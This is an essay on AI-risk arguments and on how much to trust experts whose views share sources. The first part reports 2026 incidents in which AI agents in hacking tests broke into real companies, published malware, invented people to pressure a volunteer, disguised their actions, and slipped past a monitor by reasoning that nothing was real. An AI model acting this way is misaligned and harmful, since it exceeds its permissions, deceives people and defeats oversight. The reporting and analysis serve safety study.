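Recorded AI behaviour has begun to make the source irrelevant for one premise of the risk arguments, that AI systems sometimes pursue a task in ways their developers didn't intend. Similarly, chemists can ignore Kekulé's story that the structure of benzene came to him in a daydream, because experiments have since established it. But recorded behaviour hasn't shown that more capable systems would act in unintended ways on a catastrophic scale, or that people would be unable to correct them. Anyone who believes those further claims still relies on arguments, and most people rely partly on whoever makes the arguments.

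### What happened in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the firm that built the tests had left the connection open through a configuration error. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

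The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but carried on, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its mistake, but it may have done so by chance, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran parts of the test.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The model kept writing in its reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic reran the episode with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model rated harm as more likely but mostly behaved as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

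Other companies reported similar events. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's incident to a configuration error too, but says an OpenAI agent got onto the internet on its own through an unknown flaw. OpenAI's models then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' servers in May during a test by an outside security firm. A Google security executive said the model thought the websites were part of the test (Kitson, 2026, *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*).

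The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took nearly all of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

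### Which steps of the argument this supports

The incidents mostly support the claim that nobody can reliably make an AI system pursue the goals its builders intended. Anthropic trained Claude to behave well and audited it before release, but the audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic's researchers couldn't find a single root cause in the training.

Recorded behaviour gives weaker support to the claim that systems will gather resources and resist interference because doing so helps with almost any goal. Mythos 5 looked for money and accounts that it needed for its task. When someone publicly challenged the code in the AISI case, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert, and no agent tried to prevent this. The OpenAI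 agents never copied themselves off the company's computers, according to FAI's *On the Loose* (2026).

People regained control in these cases, though not always at the first attempt. Scientific American describes a company that deleted a message board its agents were using to collaborate, but the agents built another and resumed. AISI warns that people sometimes only narrowly regained control, and that this depended on someone being vigilant.

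The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a non-profit evaluator, concludes that AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly have started running on a small scale without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made such an operation very hard to shut down. METR expected agents to find it easier to make one hard to shut down within months. In a separate review of Claude Opus 4.6 that March, METR (2026) put the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions at "very low but not negligible".

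The incidents can settle one premise of the risk arguments and still leave most of the disagreement about catastrophe unresolved. Suppose a reader gives each of the four steps in the arguments a 60 per cent chance, and so gives the conclusion about 13 per cent. If the incidents raise the step about unintended goals to 95 per cent, the conclusion rises to about 21 per cent, and even certainty about that step would raise it only to about 22. If the reader keeps that step at 95 per cent but lowers the last step to 50 per cent, reassured by how people contained the incidents, the conclusion falls to about 17 per cent.

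### Ordinary engineering failures

Many security specialists think the incidents reveal more about the companies than about the machines. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that OpenAI switched off its own safeguards, built a poor container and then described the result as a sign of how powerful its models are. She grants that the safety community can plausibly claim vindication, but writes that "conceding that the incident happened is not the same as conceding the frame." Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told *Scientific American* that people had lumped together quite different failures that shared a lack of monitoring.

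In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames one way of building agents, in which a language model produces plausible-looking plans and a program carries them out, sometimes for days without supervision. A person wouldn't always consider those plans acceptable. Newport compares this to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. He points out that nobody worries about AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, developing ambitions of its own.

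These critics are largely right about how the models reached outsiders. Anthropic says its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet. But internet access doesn't explain what the models did with it. AISI gave its agents access on purpose, so no escape was involved there. Anthropic also built an imitation of a misconfigured exercise and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Since the exercise was the same, the difference must lie in the models.

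Some of the disagreement is about the word "rogue". Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* cites experts who say the models were only pursuing the goal people had given them, in ways nobody anticipated. This explanation is meant to reassure, but it is close to what the risk arguments assume. A reader of Newport's essay made this point about the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that destroys everything to make paperclips. It doesn't rebel either, since it does what its owners asked and ignores everything they forgot to mention. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such behaviour in real AI systems "genie behavior".

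The sceptics have a better argument, which is that engineers study failures and fix them. The newer Claude models misbehaved less, and Mythos 5.1 almost never tried to get out of its test environment in an exercise where Mythos 5 had tried about 60 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the newer models may have recognised the exercises as simulations. The monitoring is also worrying, because one of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the real incident. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat the incident as unreal, and without that reasoning it flagged about half.

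Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 with extra exercises in respecting boundaries. It released a version without them, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. Klonick would see this as a firm cutting corners, a problem regulators know how to deal with. Someone more worried could accept her description and ask what happens when a firm makes the same choice with a system that people can't switch off. The incidents don't show what would happen then, because people could switch off all the systems involved.

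### Who investigates

METR is hard to describe as an outsider to the AI safety community. It says that humanity could lose control of AI more capable than people, and that it exists to find out whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Its technical staff include Ajeya Cotra, who, like Christiano, was among the people Clarke's respondents most often deferred to. If the community has a blind spot, METR could easily share it.

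METR's money comes from a wider group. About $17 million came through the Audacious Project, a fund housed at TED, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's *Updates* page reports about $71 million more in commitments over six months in 2026. The donors include large general foundations such as Pew and Packard, as well as Longview Philanthropy, which has roots in effective altruism. METR takes no money from AI companies and no longer accepts gifts from employees of the leading ones, but the companies give it free use of their models.

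METR also needs those companies to give it access. Any of the four developers in its pilot study could withdraw without the public finding out, and METR set a fairly high bar for challenging what they wanted to remove. It admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. Its membership of the community may therefore push it towards alarm and its need for access towards tact, and nobody knows which pressure is stronger. Its record doesn't clearly fit either. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was low, but two months later METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its reassuring conclusion about automated research.

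AISI's *About* page gives its budget as £66 million a year from the British government and its technical staff as more than 100. AISI doesn't have to persuade donors that AI is dangerous, though a body set up to study a danger may still lose its funding if the danger goes away. Its people have closer ties to the field than its funding does. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and Yoshua Bengio sits on its advisory board. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. The institute has no regulatory power and isn't told how companies train their models.

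The two organisations also overlap. AISI helps fund METR and plans to have METR review AISI's own incident. Anthropic has given METR wide access to investigate the Claude incidents, and METR has already investigated the one at OpenAI. Sharing an investigator makes the cases easier to compare. But if METR misunderstands how these models reason, the same mistake could appear in all three investigations, and a reader might take it for three separate findings.

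### Why an event needs less trust than a probability

A break-in leaves records with both the attacker and the victim. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. GitHub, the software platform that AISI's agents used, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules. Anthropic's July disclosure was harder to check at first because, according to Chan (2026) in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, two of the three companies it named as victims hadn't noticed anything. But Anthropic notified them, so they could check their own systems, and it later published the Mythos 5 transcript.

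A false report of this kind would be easy to expose, which limits how much the reporter's bias matters. If an organisation would report such an incident 90 per cent of the time when it had happened and 1 per cent of the time when it hadn't, its report has a likelihood ratio of 90. If a critic shows that the second figure should be 5 per cent, the ratio falls to 18, and a reader who started at 50 per cent should still be about 95 per cent sure that the incident took place.

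Suppose a forecaster would announce a high catastrophe estimate 60 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 30 per cent of the time if it weren't. The announcement is then twice as likely if the danger is real, so a reader who started at 50 per cent should move to 67 per cent. If social pressure raises the 30 per cent to 50, the reader should move only to 55 per cent. Unlike a claim about recorded behaviour, the estimate can't be checked against server logs or victims' accounts to find out whether it should have been 5 per cent instead of 20.

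Accepting Anthropic's interpretation of Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity evaluations takes much more trust in the company than accepting only that Claude got in. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept saying that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had decided that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that the company should not have based strong claims about the model's beliefs on the model's own words. The break-ins were the same in both accounts, but Anthropic's researchers still disagreed at times about what it means for a model to believe something.

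### Choosing what to test and what to report

A determined search can find enough true reports to make a weak case look strong. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents, which came from seven runs. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Most of Anthropic's transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, while AISI asked for hacking in every run, with the usual filters off and the internet available. In some of those runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Neither figure is the chance that an AI system will misbehave in an office. AISI's ten runs also weren't fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

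The original incidents are less open to the charge of selection than an argument would be, because the tests measured hacking ability and nobody designed them to produce such incidents. AISI's security staff noticed the problem because data was leaving by an unusual route. Anthropic did look for its incidents, but in records of tests that had already taken place. By contrast, Anthropic designed its later exercises to provoke the same behaviour again. Their results are useful for comparing one model with another but can't show how often the behaviour occurs elsewhere.

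Companies also influence which incidents become public, usually by disclosing less. Google confirmed its May incidents only in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. That delay would be odd if the company were using danger as an advertisement. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement very brief and vague. There may be other incidents that no journalist has found.

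Even reassuring findings depend on which cases investigators examine. Anthropic reported that Claude never tried to hide its actions or work with other agents in the four incidents it assessed, which did not include AISI's. When AISI tested Mythos 5, one of the models in those four incidents, it found one agent disguising its actions and another leaving public offers of help for other agents.

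## How much confidence shared sources should cost

People who haven't studied the risk arguments often judge them by how many well-informed people accept them. Suppose ten researchers each put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent, and a critic then shows that all ten learned the subject from the same few writers. A reader who had relied on their agreement should now give it less weight. How much less depends on how likely the ten were to agree even if they were wrong.

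### Followers who add nothing

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing by asking a follower. Goldman makes the same point about people who repeat a rumour uncritically.

Goldman proves this with likelihood ratios. If X and Y both believe a claim H, the ratio for their joint belief is the product of two others:

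[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

The first bracket measures how strongly X's belief alone supports the claim, and the second measures how much support Y's belief adds. Suppose X believes 60 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, which gives a ratio of 3.

| How Y treats claims that X believes | True ones Y accepts | False ones Y accepts | Ratio Y adds | Combined ratio |
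|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts them all | 100% | 100% | 1 | 3 |
| Accepts four in five, regardless of truth | 80% | 80% | 1 | 3 |
| Checks them, and catches many errors | 80% | 40% | 2 | 6 |
| Ignores X and judges just as well | 60% | 20% | 3 | 9 |

Goldman calls the Y in the second row a "non-discriminating reflector". This Y looks independent because he often disagrees with X, but his agreement adds no more evidence than a slavish follower's would. Members of the AI safety community do disagree with its leading writers, as several did with Yudkowsky. But their agreement with him on other points is informative only if they are more likely to reject his mistakes than his correct claims.

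According to Goldman, Y can be useful in two ways. Y might reach the belief independently of X, as a second eyewitness does. Or Y might listen to X's reasons, think of objections X missed, and accept the claim only after finding that those objections fail. Because scientists habitually criticise one another, Goldman thinks outsiders can often presume some independence among them, but can't take it for granted. He also denies that the larger group always deserves more trust. He would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

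### What a partly dependent believer adds

In 2013 the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued that an opinion that depends on someone else's can still provide some evidence. *Belief Dependence*, by the philosopher Zach Barnett, explains her argument with a logic exam. A student who can't solve one of the problems looks at the answers of three friends who are equally good at logic. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another, but the student saw Chad copy from Beth.

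Lackey replies that it matters how Chad copied Beth. If he checked her answer first, her answer has passed a test that Anna's hasn't. If he only made sure that Beth was good at logic, his decision to copy her is still some evidence that she is. If he would have copied anybody, his opinion is worthless as evidence, but Lackey attributes that to his irrationality and sees no need for a separate rule about dependence.

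Barnett agrees with her about the first two cases but explains them differently. He thinks an opinion adds nothing when an observer could have predicted it with certainty from opinions already known. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad finds and corrects half her mistakes and never changes a right answer. When the two agree, the chance that they are right is 91 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for Beth alone and 96 per cent for two independent people as reliable as Beth. If Chad appears to check her answers but never changes any, the chance stays at 83 per cent.

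Barnett objects to Lackey with an example in which nobody is irrational and nobody copies. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by the way it struts, a method that is right 90 per cent of the time and that none of them ever misapplies. They may all have discovered it separately. When they all say that a chicken is male, the chance that it is male is 90 per cent, the same as if only one of them had looked. This seems right, and Lackey's explanation doesn't cover it. A thousand people who extend the same graph of AI progress with the same ruler would be in a similar position, even if they had never met.

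Another of Barnett's cases is closer to the dispute about AI. Beth thinks of an argument that convinces Chad. How strongly his agreement supports the argument depends on how likely he would have been to accept a bad one from her, and we can't use the fact that he accepted this one to judge that. If Beth is very charismatic, his agreement is weaker evidence. AI Impacts ran a test of this kind when it included a decoy argument about music production in its study, but the participants were members of the public. A similar test on people who already work on AI safety would better show how much weight their agreement deserves.

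Dependence can also make agreement more valuable. If Beth and Chad are each right five times in six but never make the same mistake, any answer they share must be correct. Barnett considers that extreme case unrealistic, but milder versions arise when two people have different strengths or enjoy contradicting each other. Alexander and Pinker's agreement that governments should regulate AI carries some extra weight because they have spent months looking for points of disagreement.

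### How sensible people become followers

In an information cascade, people who reason well can still end up following earlier opinions, so that their own opinions add no new evidence. Suppose ten people are undecided about a claim, and each privately receives a clue that points the right way two times in three. They announce their opinions in turn, and each hears the earlier announcements but not the clues behind them.

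1. The first person's clue suggests that the claim is true, and they say so.
2. The second person's clue suggests the same, so they agree.
3. The third person's clue suggests that the claim is false. But the first two announcements reveal two clues on the other side, so this person sensibly says "true" as well.
4. The fourth person realises that the third would have said "true" whatever their clue was. That leaves the fourth in the same position as the third, and everyone after them is in it too.

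An observer who hears ten people agree has learned only the first two clues, which together make the claim 80 per cent likely. Ten independent clues pointing the same way would have made it 99.9 per cent likely. One time in nine, the first two clues are both misleading, and all ten people are wrong even if the other eight clues were good.

A commenter on Clarke's 2022 essay about deference quotes a laboratory study of this effect by the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, who found that cascades formed consistently. Some began with unrepresentative clues and continued in the wrong direction after better clues arrived.

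The cascade depends on people announcing their conclusions without their evidence. If everyone revealed their clue, the tenth person would have all ten clues. Members of the AI safety community publish their reasons at length, so a pure cascade poorly explains how the risk arguments spread. It better explains how a bare date or percentage spreads, like the forecast that Gaensbauer traced back to Demis Hassabis.

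### Common causes

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the first jury theorem in 1785. Under his theorem, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are unrelated, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and in a large enough group it is almost certain to be right. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time. This is the idea behind the wisdom of crowds and the feeling that hundreds of worried researchers can't all be mistaken.

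An opinion leader can undermine the theorem. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, point out that if most people blindly follow one person, the majority is no wiser than that person. In a very large group, a minority of followers can be enough. Suppose the voters and their leader are each right 60 per cent of the time, and one voter in ten adopts the leader's opinion. When the leader is wrong, 54 per cent of the votes are still right. If one voter in five follows the leader, the figure falls to 48 per cent, and the majority is wrong whenever the leader is.

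A secret ballot would stop voters from copying one another but wouldn't make their errors independent. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021), voters who never influence one another can still share evidence, concepts and methods, or sit in the same hot courtroom, where it is hard to think. In one of their examples, sunny weather inclines every juror to see the good in the defendant. If one juror wrongly acquits, the day was probably sunny, so the others probably made the same mistake.

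Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that shared evidence puts Condorcet's near-certainty out of reach in many expert panels, and perhaps in every courtroom. Suppose the evidence in a trial points to the truth 80 per cent of the time, and each juror has a 60 per cent chance of interpreting it correctly. Adding jurors makes the majority less likely to misread the evidence, but doesn't make the evidence more reliable. A majority of 101 jurors is right about 79 per cent of the time, and no jury, however large, can exceed 80 per cent. When the evidence is misleading, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

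People who estimate AI risk share both evidence and assumptions. They read the same capability tests, and many of them picture advanced AI as an agent with goals, which might be mistaken. Sceptics share assumptions too. If they all conclude that AI won't wipe out humanity because no technology has done so yet, they will all be wrong should AI be an exception.

### The effective number of sources

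Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as some smaller number of independent ones. If n estimates are equally reliable, and the errors of every pair have the same correlation r, the effective number is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. The formula comes from comparing variances. The variance of an unbiased estimate is its average squared error, and averaging n independent estimates divides it by n. If the errors have correlation r, averaging divides the variance by only n / (1 + (n − 1)r), because the shared part of the errors doesn't cancel out.

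With r = 0.6, ten estimates count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent estimates. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which here is about 1.7. Clemen and Winkler called such upper limits "remarkably low".

| Correlation r | Effective number of 10 estimates | Effective number of 100 estimates | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
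| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Most of the loss occurs at low correlations. A correlation of only 0.1 reduces the value of a group of ten sources by nearly half, while whether the correlation is 0.6 or 0.9 changes that value by only about half an independent source.

The usual value of r is hard to determine. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising sales from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.6. Studies of sports forecasters, economic models and doctors found correlations from 0.76 to 0.97. But these are correlations between forecasts, and the formula needs the correlation between their errors. That could be much lower, since good forecasters agree partly because they are right.

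Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, came closer to measuring errors. They used questions with known answers and recorded whether each expert's estimate was too high or too low. Eight experts in a nuclear safety study had an average correlation of 0.55, which would make them equivalent to about 1.6 independent experts. Five property investment managers had an average of 0.32, equivalent to about 2.2. These conversions are rough because they rely only on the direction of each error.

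They could reject independence in only about half of their panels, fewer than they thought many people would expect. But most of the panels where they could not reject it had few questions to test it on. Of the 12 panels with a result and at least 15 such questions, 11 showed dependence.

Experts who interpret the same evidence differently can still make highly correlated errors. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert takes a weighted average of the evidence. Suppose two forecasters use the same two pieces of evidence, and one gives the first piece twice the weight of the second while the other does the reverse. Even if the errors in the two pieces are unrelated, the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8.

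Nobody can measure r for catastrophe estimates, because there are no known answers to compare them with. Researchers could measure it for forecasts of AI progress whose target dates have passed, but those forecasts are about what AI can do, not whether anyone will control it.

### Two illustrations

The numbers in both examples are invented. In the first, a reader gives a claim a 5 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 19. Ten witnesses then support it, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If they are independent, they double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 19, and the reader should be about 98 per cent sure. If r = 0.6, the ten count as about 1.6 witnesses, which multiplies the odds by slightly less than 3 and brings the reader to about 13 per cent. One witness alone would have brought the reader to about 10 per cent, so the other nine add only a few percentage points.

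In the second, the reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is 3 per cent and meets ten people who all say 30. The reader averages everyone's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) so that the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 doesn't disappear in the average. If the reader counts as one person and the group as ten, the result is about 25 per cent. If r = 0.6, the group counts as about 1.6 people and the result is about 13 per cent.

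| Correlation r | Reader at 5% hears ten witnesses | Reader at 3% averages with ten people at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 22% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 13% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 11% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Dependence matters far more in the first column, because the method there counts each witness as new evidence. Averaging assumes that the ten people are judging much the same evidence, so even if they are independent, they can't take the reader past 30 per cent. If each had started at 3 per cent and reached 30 through a separate discovery, averaging would be much too cautious, and the reader should end up well above 30.

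A commenter on Clarke's essay proposed a different rule: people with no evidence of their own should multiply their odds by the other person's. A reader who puts the risk at 3 per cent and meets someone who puts it at 30 per cent would then move to about 1 per cent, becoming less worried after hearing from someone far more worried. Using this rule amounts to assuming that the other person started at 50 per cent and found reasons to come down. Readers need some idea of where a person started before combining that person's estimate with their own.

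The first column may also overstate the value of the witnesses' agreement. The effective number suits numerical estimates with bell-shaped errors, and witnesses who say only yes or no can provide weaker evidence than it implies. Suppose each witness says yes to two thirds of true claims and a third of false ones, and there is a 10 per cent chance that nine of them copied the tenth. If the claim is true, all ten would say yes less than 2 per cent of the time if they were independent, but 67 per cent of the time if nine had copied. Unanimity is therefore a sign of copying, and it should raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 5 per cent to only about 11 per cent. Published estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary widely, which is evidence against copying on that scale.

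### Dependence is not bias

In both illustrations, dependence lowered the reader's estimate only because the reader started below the group. Learning that sources are dependent moves readers back towards the estimate they would otherwise hold. If a reader would otherwise put the chance of catastrophe at 60 per cent, hearing ten people put it at 30 lowers the reader's estimate, and finding out that all ten share a source raises it part of the way back.

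A critic needs evidence of upward bias to say that the shared estimate is too high. The last column of this table shows the case where the critic has that evidence and social pressure has tripled the odds that each of the ten people gives.

| Reader's own estimate | After ten independent people at 30% | If r = 0.6 | If r = 0.6 and pressure tripled their odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 25% | 13% | 7% |
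| 60% | 32% | 41% | 26% |

Dependence moves the two readers' estimates in opposite directions, while the bias lowers both. A critic who shows only that the community is small and closely connected has justified the estimates in the third column but not those in the fourth. Dependence still makes a large error more likely, in either direction. Averaging ten independent estimates cuts the typical error to about a third of one person's, but if the estimates are correlated at r = 0.6, the error is still 80 per cent of one person's.

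A group's opinions can be biased even if its members formed them independently. The commenter who quoted Anderson and Holt mentions that about 70 per cent of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards the existence of God, compared with 16 per cent of all respondents to the same survey. Believers are probably more likely to take up the subject, much as Sempere's colleagues said of AI risk, and that would bias the 70 per cent figure upwards even if every philosopher had reached the view alone. Some of the difference could also be due to what philosophers of religion have learned.

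### Readers with a view of their own

Learning that sources are correlated usually lowers a reader's confidence less if the reader has already assessed the arguments. Suppose two readers both start at 3 per cent. One never studies the question, counts ten worried people, moves to 25 per cent and then falls to 13 on learning that r is 0.6. The other studies the arguments and reaches 20 per cent before consulting anyone. Averaging with the same ten people takes this reader to 29 per cent, and learning about the correlation lowers that only to 26.

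But if the second reader learned to judge the arguments from the same writers as the group, they are better described as an eleventh member of the group, and eleven people with r = 0.6 still count as only about 1.6 independent people. The reader would then fall back on the 3 per cent estimate they held before they started reading. Averaging that with the group's estimate, which now includes their own, gives about 13 per cent, the same result as for the reader who never studied the arguments.

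Few readers will be at either extreme. Someone who read Yudkowsky and then spent a month with his best critics is less dependent than someone who read only Yudkowsky, but probably couldn't say what their own r is. They could at least work out the answer at each extreme, here 13 and 26 per cent, and treat the difference as part of their uncertainty.

### Keeping two numbers

Forecasters try to limit the problem by keeping two views separate: the impression they would form from the evidence and arguments alone, and the view they hold after taking other people's opinions into account. The latter is usually the better guide to action, since ignoring well-informed people makes them more likely to be wrong, but their own impression is more useful to other forecasters, who can decide for themselves how much to defer.

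Suppose Ann's own impression is that the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent, while Bob's and Carol's are both 3 per cent. Bob averages his log-odds with Ann's and tells people 10 per cent. Carol then averages Ann's 30, Bob's 10 and her own 3 in the same way, and also gets 10. If Bob had told her his original 3 per cent, she would have got 7. Carol thinks she has given Ann's impression a third of the weight, but she has given it half, because it also reached her through Bob.

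Clarke's essay includes sample answers for people who report a forecast. In one, the speaker has spent half an hour putting their own numbers into the biological anchors model and gets a median of 2030, but doesn't know whether to believe all of the model's assumptions. In another, the speaker defers to Ajeya Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most. Both answers are more useful than a year alone, since a listener who has already counted Cotra's forecast can leave out the second speaker's.

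The two numbers are hard to keep separate. One commenter says that they tend to blend over time, and that people who adopt a cleverer person's estimate often discard the model that produced their own. Their estimate may become slightly more accurate, but they no longer know what new evidence should change it. Even an honest impression comes partly from years of conversation, so it is never fully independent.

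Researchers could still ask survey respondents for both numbers, their impression before deferring to anyone and their final view. Clarke's survey included a question about whom respondents deferred to. The answers can show that two people share a source, but not how much either's estimate would change without it. If the impressions varied much more than the final views, that would suggest that deference was producing much of the agreement.
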